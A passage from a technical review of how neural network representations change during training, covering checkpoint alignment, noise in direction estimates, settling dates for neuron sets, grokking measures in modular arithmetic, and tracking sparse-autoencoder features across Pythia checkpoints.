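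Orthogonal Procrustes alignment estimates the common rotation, so that researchers can separate it from other changes. It finds the matrix Q that minimises

‖XQ − Y‖, subject to QᵀQ = I.

*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) gives the exact solution. The singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, a rotation, a stretch and another rotation. The best alignment, Q* = UVᵀ, leaves out the stretch, though it may also include a reflection. The relative error after alignment, ‖XQ* − Y‖ ÷ ‖Y‖, measures the change that no rotation can remove.

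For a single direction, the useful quantity is an aligned cosine:

aligned cosine = (Q*ᵀd(s)) · d(t).

The aligned cosine compares the two directions after rotating the earlier one along with the rest of the space. Klabunde and colleagues describe a similar procedure for following the embeddings of individual words over time. Suppose the whole space turns by 30 degrees and a concept's direction turns by 35 degrees in the same plane. The ordinary cosine is 0.82, but the aligned cosine is 0.996 because the direction moved only 5 degrees relative to everything else.

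The choice between the two cosines depends on the question. An aligned cosine near 1 shows that the direction kept its place relative to the rest of the representation. But if the whole representation has rotated, a probe from an earlier checkpoint would still be less accurate unless it was rotated too.

Alignment can greatly change measured similarity. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compares image classifiers trained from different random seeds. On a standard set of small images, the average correlation between matching activations was 0.005 before alignment and 0.902 after. CKA, which needs no alignment, was 0.924. Separate training runs are an extreme case because their coordinates arise independently, whereas checkpoints from one run share a training history.

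A rotation in 128 dimensions has 8,128 adjustable quantities, so it can fit noise if there are few inputs. The inputs used to find Q should therefore differ from those used to judge the result. The Procrustes distance is also sensitive to scale, so it grows if weight decay shrinks all activations equally, even though no direction has turned. Normalising the representations corrects for this, and *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) notes that the distance then lies between 0 and 2. The aligned cosine doesn't need this correction, because rescaling X or Y leaves Q* unchanged.

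Alignment makes the most sense in the residual stream, which, unlike neuron activations, has no built-in axes. *Measured or Real?* points out that a common type of neuron never outputs a negative number, whereas rotating a set of non-negative activations usually produces some negative values. Rotating neuron activations is therefore more than a harmless change of coordinates, and aligning them may hide a real change in what individual neurons do.

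### The size of the noise

One can estimate the noise in a direction by finding it twice at the same checkpoint, using separate samples of inputs. If the two estimates have a cosine of 0.95, the same cosine between two checkpoints is no evidence that the direction moved. If the noise is independent and equally large at both checkpoints, dividing the observed cosine by 0.95 corrects for the noise on average, so an observed cosine of 0.90 corresponds to a true one of about 0.95. The same check would show how much of the 20-degree angle that van der Wal and colleagues found between neighbouring Pythia checkpoints comes from refitting the probes.

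Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, built a dating method around such repeated measurements. The study used 35 checkpoints of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming, covering two trillion tokens of training. For each of 169 Python language elements, such as the "for" loop, Wilam identified the 5% of neurons that responded most to it and tracked which neurons were in that set. Dating when a set of neurons settles poses the same problems as dating when a direction settles.

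Wilam generated the test prompts twice from the same design. At a trained checkpoint, the two versions of a set overlapped by about 84%, so measurement noise alone produced a turnover of about 16%. Random sets would overlap by 5%. In the untrained model the overlap was 28%, so noise can change greatly during training, and one estimate may not suit every checkpoint.

Repeating a measurement shows only the noise from things that vary between the repeats. Wilam's two batteries of prompts used the same core examples with different surrounding code, so their disagreement did not include the effect of choosing other core examples. Wilam estimated that effect separately by resampling the core examples. For SAEs, the equivalent would be to train a second SAE from another random seed at the same checkpoint, as well as changing the inputs.

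### Comparing at a fixed gap

A model has more time to change between distant checkpoints than between close ones. In Wilam's ladder, change slowed over the later period, with turnover in excess of noise falling from 0.53 to 0.35 at a fixed gap of 50,000 to 100,000 steps. Neighbouring checkpoints still shared fewer of a set's neurons near the end (49%) than at around 70 billion tokens (66%), because the gaps between checkpoints had grown from 1,000 steps early on to 91,000.

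Dividing by the number of steps does not solve this problem. In the earlier example with independent turns, the direction moves 4.4 degrees over one interval but only about 20 degrees over 20 intervals, or 1 degree per interval. If late checkpoints were 20 times as far apart as early ones, the direction would seem to be moving less than a quarter as fast, even though its motion had not changed. Wilam divided this way in an early draft, which wrongly described the rate of change as roughly constant.

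### A dating rule and how it failed

Before examining the OpenCoder checkpoints, Wilam wrote down a rule for deciding when a set of neurons had settled. Each checkpoint was compared with a later one trained on between 1.25 and 2 times as many tokens. A set counted as settled once the share of its neurons still in the set at the later checkpoint rose above 70% and stayed there until the end of the series.

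Twelve sets appeared to settle at the same checkpoint, at 1.527 trillion tokens, because the partner checkpoints were unevenly spaced. Near the end of training, only close partners were available, since more distant ones would have come after the last checkpoint. Close partners share more neurons, and this alone lifted the sets over the threshold. For one set at a single checkpoint, the kept share was 61% with a partner at 1.56 times the tokens and 72% with a partner at 1.25 times, so the set counted as settled only with the closer partner.

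Another version of the rule, which chose partners by the number of training steps, failed in the same way. All 13 dates it gave were at the checkpoint with the shortest available gap in the final part of training.

The end of the series caused a separate problem. A curve that crosses the threshold at the last usable point automatically stays above it until the end, because there are no later points where it could fall back. Both sets of false dates fell at that last point. A similar problem occurred at the start of a short extra training branch with a falling learning rate. Nearly every curve in that branch was above the threshold from the beginning, so all 169 sets appeared to have settled at the first checkpoint.

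Wilam's corrected rule accepts a date only under these conditions:

- The curve crosses the threshold during the series, with at least one checkpoint below it beforehand.
- At least two checkpoints follow the crossing.
- The two ways of choosing partners, by tokens and by steps, give the same date.
- From the crossing onwards, the kept share stays above the threshold at every available distance within the range of 1.25 to 2 times the tokens.

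A crossing in the last two checkpoints gets no verdict. Under this rule, none of the 169 sets settled during the main training run.

Wilam changed the rule after seeing the data, so the corrected version lacks the protection of an analysis fixed in advance. A strict rule might also miss real settling. To test this, Wilam inserted artificial settling points into the measured curves. The rule found about 99% of abrupt ones at every date tested, from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens, and gave no false dates in 338 unaltered curves. It also found nearly all gradual settling up to 500 billion tokens, but none at 1 trillion or later, because those curves were still levelling off when the series ended. The absence of a date therefore rules out abrupt settling over most of the run, but not gradual settling that began late. The dates the rule did find were at or after the true ones, so they are upper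 bounds.

One can use the same conditions to tell when a direction settled by replacing the share of neurons with the noise-corrected cosine between checkpoints a fixed gap apart. The estimated time can't be more precise than the spacing between checkpoints. If the change between two neighbouring checkpoints is smaller than the noise, the measurement can't distinguish them, and adding checkpoints between them would not help.

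### Linear and logarithmic spacing

The spacing of checkpoints can also change how training looks overall. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers for 150,000 steps to continue a numerical pattern from examples in the input. They analysed 2,203 checkpoints from each run, combining a linear series, saved every 100 steps, with a logarithmic series, whose gaps grow in proportion to the step number.

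They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, to the models' outputs at all checkpoints. The logarithmic series alone gave results similar to those from the full set, but the linear series gave noticeably different ones. PCA weights every checkpoint equally, so the spacing determines how much each period of training affects the result. About 1% of the linear checkpoints fall within the first 1% of training, compared with nearly half of the distinct logarithmic ones. Neither spacing is the correct one. Logarithmic checkpoints show rapid early changes in detail but leave wide gaps late in training, when one is most likely to ask whether a direction has settled.

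Carroll and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the shape of such plots. A random walk produces smooth curves with turning points when PCA reduces it to two dimensions, so a bend in a trajectory does not necessarily mark a new phase of learning. They treated the bends in their own plots as meaningful only because those bends coincided with changes in the models' error on unfamiliar tasks.

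Pythia's public checkpoints are spaced logarithmically at first and evenly afterwards, so cosine similarities between adjacent checkpoints would mix changes in the model with changes in the gap. Comparing the checkpoint at step t with the one at step 2t treats early and late training the same way, but it measures change per doubling of training. A direction that turns at a constant rate per step would then seem to speed up, whereas comparisons 1,000 steps apart would show a constant speed.

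## When do representations settle in models that grok?

In models that grok, the structure that implements the general rule develops between memorisation and the grokking onset, and much of it is still changing when held-out accuracy jumps. The weight matrices then keep losing unneeded directions for a while. Representations therefore settle late compared with memorisation, though sometimes well before training ends.

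### Better representations before better answers

Chou and colleagues studied the period before the onset by measuring the readout (the last linear layer) separately from its input representation. They trained transformers and networks without attention on addition modulo 113, on combining permutations of five objects, and on sparse parity. In sparse parity, the answer depends on three of 40 input values, and the network must learn which three.

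Their main measure of the representation is its critical dimension. The representations of all inputs with the same answer form one cloud of points. Projecting the clouds for different answers onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions pushes them closer together. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which linear boundaries still separate the clouds at least half the time. A low value means the answers are easy to tell apart.

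For example, two disc-shaped clouds of radius 1 in a plane stay separate when projected onto 87% of randomly chosen lines if their centres are 10 apart, so the critical dimension is 1. If their centres are 2.5 apart, they stay separate on only 41% of lines, so the critical dimension is 2.

Chou and colleagues used this measure to test the lazy-to-rich account of grokking, which Tanishq Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023. In the lazy regime, the network's features hardly change from their random starting state, and most of the learning happens in the readout. In the rich regime, the features reorganise. If grokking is a switch from lazy to rich, the critical dimension should stay flat until grokking begins and then drop.

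Instead, it fell gradually. Between 20% and 80% of the total drop for training inputs came before the onset, depending on the task and the type of network. For held-out inputs, the range was 5% to 50%. The low end of the held-out range is close to what the lazy-to-rich account predicts, so the case for revising that account is stronger for some tasks than for others. At least half of the drop for held-out inputs came after the onset, so the representation had not settled by then.

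The readout stayed fitted to the training set. A training step that improves the readout's answer to one input also affects its answers to inputs with similar representations, which helps if those inputs have the same answer. Chou and colleagues found that, before grokking began, similarity between representations matched shared answers much more closely among training inputs than among held-out ones, so updates to the readout mainly improved answers on the training set. This gap was widest around when training accuracy reached 100%, and it shrank towards zero as grokking completed. It was much smaller in comparison networks that learned the same tasks without grokking.

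They also measure the probe gap. They fit a new linear probe to the representation, using the model's training examples, and compare its accuracy with the model's. If the probe is more accurate on held-out inputs, the representation supports better answers than the model's readout gives.

The probe was most useful for re-examining a case of grokking that Liu, Michaud and Tegmark reported in 2022 on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They multiplied the initial weights by more than four and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Chou and colleagues found that before the late rise in accuracy, the probe's performance fell and the critical dimension went up. The representation was deteriorating, unlike in the arithmetic tasks. Final accuracy was also only about 80%, while a much simpler method can reach 98%.

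When they went back to normal initial weights and the full training set, the delay in generalisation disappeared, and they concluded that grokking on MNIST was an artefact of the training setup. The disappearance alone is weak evidence for this, since models trained on modular arithmetic also stop grokking when they have plenty of training data. The falling probe accuracy is a better reason to treat MNIST separately.

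### Learning while the training loss is flat

Training curves can hide this kind of progress almost completely. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31, using 768 of the 961 possible pairs. Before these runs, they chose a window from update 4,500 to 12,000. Within it, every network got all its training pairs right and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

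The loss was flat at about 1.5, so the networks typically gave the right answer a probability of only about 22%. Training accuracy can still be perfect at that level if every wrong answer gets a lower probability.

The optimiser is unusual because each update has the same length before weight decay, however small the gradient, so the weights can keep moving when the loss is flat. In the hidden layer, each update also moves the weights equally along all the main axes of the gradient. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found their settings through a search that took held-out accuracy into account, then tested them on fresh runs. In deeper networks, when they replaced the hidden-layer update with an ordinary gradient of fixed length, the networks still generalised, but the training loss kept falling. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn a general rule while its training loss is flat,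 but it gives little evidence of how often this happens with standard optimisers.

To see what was changing inside, they measured the Fourier fraction, the share of the variation in hidden activations that depends only on the sum a + b. The calculation has three steps:

1. Average each neuron's activation over all pairs with the same sum.
2. Subtract the neuron's overall mean and add up the squares over all pairs and neurons.
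3. Divide by the same total calculated without the averaging in step 1.

The Fourier fraction is 1 for a neuron that computes cos(w(a + b)) and 0 for one that computes cos(wa) + cos(wb), because the averaging cancels out the second expression. Squaring the second expression gives a fraction of 0.4, since the square contains the useful term cos(w(a + b)) along with terms that depend on a − b or on one input alone. A network can therefore solve the task with a fraction well below 1.

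In the 20 runs, the fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 during the window. We can't tell from the fraction alone whether the useful activity grew or the rest shrank.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fitted a new readout to the hidden activations at regular intervals, using only the training pairs and never putting it into the network. This readout first reached 90% held-out accuracy at update 6,500 in every run, while the networks themselves reached that accuracy between updates 9,631 and 11,665. This agrees with Chou and colleagues' account, in which the hidden layer could support the general rule well before the network's own readout made good use of it.

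However, the lead depends on how one fits the new readout. In one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113, the same kind of refitted readout reached 50% accuracy later than the network in all ten runs, by a median of 1,200 updates. The readout gave equal weight to all 56 frequencies, but the transformer's representation contained only 7 to 13 of them at that point. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan restricted the readout to the eight strongest frequencies, it led the network by a median of 700 updates.

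But the network's own scores, restricted to the same eight frequencies, had about the same lead. The early success in the transformer therefore came mostly from filtering out memorised terms, as restricted loss does, rather than from a better readout. A probe that trails the model also doesn't prove that the representation formed late, because the probe may be a poor match for the representation.

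### Sudden and gradual changes around the onset

Some measures change abruptly at the onset. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) looks for loops in the token embeddings of two-layer transformers trained on modular addition. The method connects all points closer than some distance, then gradually increases that distance. A loop appears when a ring of points joins up and disappears when the connections fill in the hole. A loop is more prominent if it survives over a wider range of distances. Numbers arranged around a circle produce a very prominent loop.

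For addition modulo 197, the prominence of the largest loop stayed at its starting level of about 0.08 while the model memorised the training data. It rose sharply as the model generalised, then levelled off between 0.20 and 0.25. The rise came around steps 15,000 to 20,000 when the model trained on 30% of the pairs, and around steps 35,000 to 45,000 when it trained on 20%. Held-out accuracy was delayed similarly. When Tang and colleagues shuffled so many training labels that the model could no longer generalise, the prominence did not rise.

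The sudden rise is compatible with the gradual improvement that Chou and colleagues found. Points scattered widely around a circle leave no clear hole in the middle. The scatter can shrink steadily for a long time before a hole opens, and the loop measure responds only once it does. Tang and colleagues also estimated the local dimension of the hidden states, which is the number of directions in which nearby points vary. It rose to between 20 and 25 during memorisation and dropped to about 5 at the onset, so the loop emerged as the representation was becoming more compact.

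The drop in dimensionality may start slightly before the models generalise. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) tracked the effective dimensionality of activations in every layer and found that it stayed high for most of training, then collapsed shortly before grokking in all runs analysed. The collapse was strongest in the deepest hidden layer.

At least one geometric property reaches its final value much sooner. In *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026) re-examined the public training run on addition modulo 113 where Nanda and colleagues had found the rotation rule. For each of the five key frequencies, they measured how much the MLP distorts small circles around its inputs. A distortion of 0 means the circles stay round, as they would under the ideal rotation rule, and 1 means the MLP flattens them into a line.

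The median distortion across frequencies fell from 0.94 at the start of training to 0.49 at epoch 200 and 0.391 at epoch 1,400. At epoch 40,000 it was 0.390. The five frequencies' share of the variation in the output scores grew mostly much later, rising from 10% to 90% between epochs 5,400 and 11,400.

The distortion had not settled by epoch 1,400. Although the distortion at epoch 1,400 matches that at epoch 40,000, the values for individual frequencies rose and fell in between. Fuentes and colleagues could see this because they measured all 500 checkpoints, but their timing results come from a single run.

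Early signs of structure can also appear in networks that never generalise. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, measured how strongly the embeddings of one-layer transformers concentrate on a few frequencies. This concentration increased before the onset of grokking in nearly every model that grokked, but also in all seven that memorised the training set without generalising, so an early increase was not enough to tell which models would grok.

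### Weight matrices compress just after the onset

Mehendale and Chopra trained transformers on addition modulo 97, using 30% of the pairs as training data. All 30 models in their main group memorised the training set within 250 steps, and 29 of them grokked within the 25,000 steps of training. The onset of grokking, defined as 95% held-out accuracy, ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000. This wide range makes it possible to tell whether a later change follows memorisation or generalisation, which is hard when both always happen at the same time.

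The change they studied is a fall in the effective rank of the weight matrices. It depends on how evenly the singular values of a matrix, its stretch factors, are spread. If pᵢ is each one's share of their total, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

A matrix with four equal singular values has an effective rank of 4. If one of the four accounts for 70% of the total and the others for 10% each, the effective rank is about 2.6.

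Effective rank also falls for a reason unrelated to grokking. The random starting weights spread over all directions, and weight decay shrank them to about 2% of their original size by step 4,000. This alone lowered the effective rank of the matrix that feeds the MLP to about 60% of its starting value. Mehendale and Chopra therefore looked only at training after step 4,000.

They found a second, sharper fall. On average, it was steepest about 900 steps after the onset, whether the onset came early or late. The time of the steepest fall varied by about 500 steps relative to the onset, compared with more than 4,200 relative to memorisation. The fall typically began about 1,900 steps before the onset, when held-out accuracy was around a third, and 63% of it came after the onset.

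Comparing models at the same training step gives further evidence that the compression is tied to generalisation rather than training time. At step 10,000, the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the squared singular values of the matrix that feeds the MLP averaged 77 in models that had not yet reached their onset and 43 in models that had passed it. It was 84 in the model from this group that never grokked. From step 4,000 to the end of training, effective rank fell by about 60% in models that grokked and by 15% to 23% in the seven that did not.

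Effective rank doesn't measure how much a model depends on a weight matrix. To measure this, Mehendale and Chopra replaced one matrix at a time with a version that kept only its strongest singular directions, and counted how many directions were needed to keep the change in the model's outputs within 10%. Counting the directions needed to preserve accuracy is less reliable, because a model that scores the right answers far above the alternatives can lose many directions before any answer changes.

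The table gives this count for the MLP's input matrix, and the range of counts across that matrix, the MLP's output matrix, the embedding and the unembedding.

| Steps from onset | Held-out accuracy | Directions needed, MLP input matrix | Range across four matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3,000 | 16% | 28 | 27–53 |
| −500 | 82% | 18 | 17–24 |
| 0 | 97% | 16 | 11–17 |
| +3,000 | 100% | 14 | 9–14 |

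At the end of training, the four matrices needed between 8 and 13 directions. The embeddings mostly used about four frequencies. Each frequency takes a cosine and a sine direction, so one would expect about 8 directions from the rotation rule.

In three of the four matrices, the count was halfway through its fall 740 to 960 steps before the onset, well before effective rank fell most steeply. Weight decay probably explains the lag. After the outputs stop depending on a direction, the weights along it take on the order of 1,000 steps to shrink at this strength of weight decay. The fourth matrix, the embedding, narrowed at the onset and kept narrowing afterwards.

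The timing in the transformer does not hold for every model that groks. In a network without attention trained on squared error, the number of directions needed to preserve the outputs never fell, and nearly all of the drop in effective rank came long after the onset.

### Testing compression as a cause

If low rank caused a network to grok, imposing it from the start should make grokking begin earlier. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by writing a weight matrix as a product W = AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, so that the rank of W cannot exceed r. Writing a matrix as a product changes how it trains even when its rank is not limited. For the matrix that feeds the MLP, this change alone delayed the mean onset of grokking from step 10,500 to step 14,100. Each rank-limited network should therefore be compared with one that uses a product without a rank limit, rather than with the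 original network.

| Maximum rank | MLP input matrix: runs that grokked | Mean onset | Embedding: runs that grokked | Mean onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (no cap) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | – |

The finished solution needs about 13 directions of the MLP input matrix and 8 of the embedding, so rank caps of 16 or more are high enough to allow it. Yet caps of that size on the MLP input matrix never made the mean onset earlier, and capping the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking. The means cover only the runs that grokked, so the early onset at rank 8 comes from a single run and is not evidence of faster learning.

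These results count against the idea that low rank causes grokking, but each setting had only five runs. The embedding results are also erratic, with four runs grokking at a cap of 24 and only one at 32. The caps applied from the first step, when a network may need spare directions to find useful ones, so removing directions after memorisation might still help. The caps also do not directly test the collapse in activation dimensionality, which *How to Tame Grokking* suggests may be part of the mechanism.

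### Comparisons outside modular arithmetic

Late settling is not typical of everything that transformers learn. Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, compared a model that groks with models that acquire in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the current input without any change to the weights. They measured how far a weight matrix M at step t is from its final state at step T:

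distance(t) = minimum over A of ‖A·M(t) − M(T)‖,

where A can be any square matrix of the right size. The distance is zero if some linear transformation turns the earlier matrix into the final one. It therefore ignores changes in the strength of directions and responds when the matrix starts to read from different ones.

In attention-only transformers with one to four layers, the distance fell early and then levelled off, often before or at about the same time as in-context learning emerged. In a transformer that grokked modular arithmetic, the distance stayed high long after the training loss had fallen, then dropped when held-out performance improved.

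The measure is uninformative when M(t) is invertible, because some choice of A then makes the distance zero whatever the final matrix is. It can still be informative for a single attention head, whose matrices usually have low rank. Like any comparison with the final checkpoint, it must also reach its best value at the end of training. The contrast between the two kinds of model is harder to dismiss, since the same measure gave opposite results in them.

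Mainali and Teixeira had a theoretical reason to track directions separately from their strengths. They solved the training of a simplified linear transformer exactly. In their solution, the strength a of each direction grows from a starting value a₀ to a final value a∞ along an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = a∞·a₀ ÷ (a₀ + (a∞ − a₀)·exp(−2t/τ)).

The time constant τ is inversely proportional to the square of the input variance along that direction, so doubling the variance divides τ by four. But the solution assumes that the weights line up with the main directions of the data from the start. It is therefore compatible with directions settling before their strengths do, but it cannot explain why they would, or why they settle late in grokking.

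A structure can gradually become important to a model's behaviour, as happens in the language task of line breaking. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks using a count of characters, which it represents as a position along a curve in activation space. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer on synthetic text with a fixed line width to see how such a curve develops.

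The counting curve emerged suddenly, just as the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Ablating the subspace that contains the curve had no effect early in training, but it did more and more damage to the model's predictions as the curve approached its final shape. This growing damage is useful evidence because ablation tests whether the model depends on a structure, whereas a probe or a loop measure only detects it. It also suggests that the curve was still changing shape when the model first started to use it.

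Number representations in language models develop more smoothly. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) tracked periodic patterns in them, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, during training. The strength of these patterns and the accuracy of linear probes rose steadily from the start, with no sudden transition. The paper attributes this to language models constantly training on new text, which leaves no fixed set of examples to memorise first. If so, the late settling in modular arithmetic has a lot to do with training repeatedly on a small dataset, and should not be expected by default in language models.

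### How far "settles early" holds

Whether a representation settles early depends on whether one measures from the onset or as a share of the whole run. The wave patterns that 575-lab tracked in the modulo 113 run settled at epoch 15,000, about 5,000 epochs after the onset but only 38% of the way through the run. If 575-lab had stopped training at epoch 20,000, the same patterns would have settled three-quarters of the way through. Experimenters choose the length of a run, so this percentage depends more on the schedule than on the model.

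Weight subspaces in grokking models appear to settle around the onset or later. Mehendale and Chopra provide the most direct comparison, from a network without attention that reached its onset at about step 12,600 of 100,000. At several checkpoints, they compared the 89 strongest directions on the output side of its first weight matrix with the final 89, using the average cosine of the principal angles. The overlap was 0.84 around the onset, 0.93 at step 20,000 and 0.98 at step 50,000, compared with 0.77 for random subspaces of that size. The overlap had to rise towards 1 because the comparison was with the final checkpoint, but a score so close to chance at the onset shows that much of the final subspace was not yet in place.

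Whether activation directions have settled is a separate question, because a direction can stay fixed while the weight subspace containing it changes. For instance, weight decay could remove dozens of memorising directions from a matrix without rotating the cosine direction for frequency 14. Conversely, applying the same rotation to all activations moves every direction but does not change the effective rank of any matrix.

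The activation measures used so far cannot settle this question, because such a rotation leaves them unchanged. Critical dimension and refitted readouts depend on how separable the answers are, the loop measure depends on distances between points, and the Fourier fraction depends on total activity across neurons. These measures can show when structure appears, but not when its directions stop turning. The test by Liu and colleagues, in which the final directions were useful before they became prominent, hints that some directions may be in place early.

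The public checkpoints for modular addition allow a better test. One could find the cosine and sine directions for each key frequency at every checkpoint, then compare them between checkpoints a fixed interval apart, both before and after correcting for a common rotation. This would show whether the directions were already in place when the network began to generalise, or rotated as the weights changed.

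## Do sparse features keep their direction during language-model training?

Many features that SAEs find in language models keep changing direction for much of training, even after they start responding to the same inputs as in the finished model. Researchers have found this both with separately trained SAEs and with SAEs that build on one another. But they compared directions without first correcting for any rotation shared by all the features, so the features may have moved less relative to one another than the results suggest.

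### Recognising a feature at another checkpoint

The numbering of SAE features is arbitrary, so if two SAEs are trained separately, feature 512 in one is unrelated to feature 512 in the other. Features then have to be matched between the SAEs. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, point out that this matching is error-prone, because SAEs with different random seeds learn partly different features. A feature without a match may therefore still exist in the model.

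Researchers can match features by direction or by firing pattern, meaning which inputs activate a feature and how strongly. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) proves that neither kind of similarity constrains the other, even when both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly. Suppose all activations lie along one direction, and two SAEs each use one feature for questions and another for statements. The question feature in the first SAE then has the same direction as the statement feature in the second, but the two never fire together. Now suppose every activation contains equal amounts of two perpendicular directions, and each SAE has one feature for each direction. All the features then fire identically, although some are perpendicular to others.

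In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) matched features between neighbouring checkpoints by their firing patterns. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) for every checkpoint and layer they studied, ran all the SAEs on the same 20,000 tokens, and calculated the correlation r between the activations of features at neighbouring checkpoints. They chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation and accepted pairs with r of at least 0.5.

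Separate training does not force features to keep similar directions, but the matching threshold does require matched features to have somewhat similar firing patterns. A feature whose responses change sharply therefore counts as one death and one birth. A chain of accepted matches can also join features with little in common. If each of five links had a correlation of 0.5 and the changes were independent, the first and last features would have an expected correlation of only 0.03.

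One-to-one matching can also hide continuity, because an SAE may split a feature into several narrower ones. Suvorikova and colleagues show that a part with a share s of the original feature's energy (its average squared activation) has a firing similarity of √s to the original. If a feature splits into five equal parts, each has a similarity of about 0.45, so the feature would be counted as dead under a threshold of 0.5. Their method can instead divide a feature's energy among several counterparts.

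*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAE-Track, which starts each sparse autoencoder (SAE) with the weights of the SAE from the previous checkpoint. Every feature keeps the same index, so features don't need to be matched between checkpoints. The first SAE was trained on 300 million tokens and each later one on 5 or 15 million.

Xu and colleagues justify SAE-Track by arguing that a model's activations change only slightly at each training step. They prove that with bounded gradients and a small enough learning rate, the change per step stays below any chosen limit ε. But from step 23,000 of their main model's training, they used only every fifth public checkpoint, so consecutive SAEs were 5,000 steps apart. The proof only limits the change in activations over that gap to 5,000ε.

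Starting from old weights can make a feature's direction seem stable, because brief retraining may not move it. A feature can also keep its number while its meaning changes. One feature in Pythia-410M first fired on the word "firm" in any sense, but by the end of training it fired only where "firm" meant a company.

The third method is a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on several checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied it to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. If aₜ(x) is the activation for input x at checkpoint t, the crosscoder computes

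f(x) = σ(Σₜ Eₜaₜ(x) + b)

âₜ(x) = Dₜf(x) + cₜ,

where the sum runs over all checkpoints, σ sets weak activations to zero, and b and cₜ are constants. Each feature has one strength in f(x) that all the checkpoints share, but its own column in every decoder matrix Dₜ. The column's direction can turn, and its length measures how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint. Ge and colleagues checked this by training linear probes to predict when each feature fires. The probes made smaller errors where the columns were longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

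A crosscoder can't show whether firing patterns settle before directions do, because feature strengths are shared across checkpoints. A feature can be turned off at some checkpoints, but it can't respond to different inputs early and late in training. A feature whose meaning shifts gradually would have to appear as two features, one fading as the other grows. Ge and colleagues also gave the decoders the same starting weights at every checkpoint, which could make the directions somewhat artificially similar.

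### How long features last

Stecher and colleagues studied four layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They call a feature a persistent carrier if they could follow it through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 carriers in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M.

By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, 73% of the carriers in Pythia-160M and 59% of those in Pythia-410M were present. Pythia-160M still predicted text poorly at that point, with a loss above 5 nats, compared with about 2.9 at the end of training. About a third of the carriers were already weakly active in the untrained networks.

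The definition of a carrier favours early features, since a feature that appears after step 40,000 can't be present at four checkpoints. When Stecher and colleagues required five checkpoints instead, the share of carriers present by step 1,000 rose to 86%, and when they required six, it rose to 100%. They treat this as a sign of early commitment, but the 100% follows from the definition, because step 1,000 is one of the six checkpoints.

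Pythia-160M had about 3,200 active features in the four layers at step 1,000, and only 37 of them became carriers. A classifier that used six properties of the features' firing at that step, such as how many tokens activated them, ranked a future carrier above a feature that did not become one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. However, only four of the 37 features it ranked highest became carriers.

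The paper's count of 51 carriers is hard to reconcile with another of its figures. Reportedly, 43% of the quarter of features that fired most broadly at step 1,000 survived until the end. That would be more than 300 features, and all of them should have met even the strictest definition of a carrier. Carriers may have had to meet some further condition, such as firing broadly at the end. If so, the 51 are a less natural group than the definition implies.

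Ge and colleagues found two main kinds of feature. Some existed in the untrained network and mostly faded, while others began to form around step 1,000. Most of the second kind were strong in more than 60% of the checkpoints. But 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%, came from step 1,000 or later, so a feature could pass 60% just by appearing at step 1,000 and staying.

Long-lived features commonly form early, but other features form much later. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token formed mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A language model rated 100 features in Pythia-160M for complexity, and the more complex ones tended to peak later, though the correlation was only 0.31.

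A feature can also seem to die because the whole layer has changed. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active SAE features fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, while the model's loss kept improving. The activations were concentrating into fewer dimensions, and their effective rank had dropped to 13 by the end. Too little SAE training did not explain the loss of features, since training the SAE on ten times as much data gave 38 active features at the final checkpoint instead of 37. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction harmed the model more than replacing them with their average, so the SAE no longer described the layer well enough to show which features the model still had.

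### When directions stop turning

Stecher and colleagues found that each carrier's firing pattern at step 1,000 already had a high correlation with its final pattern. The cosine between its decoder directions at step 1,000 and at the end of training was close to chance, and this cosine rose as training continued. Pythia-160M's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of only 0.036.

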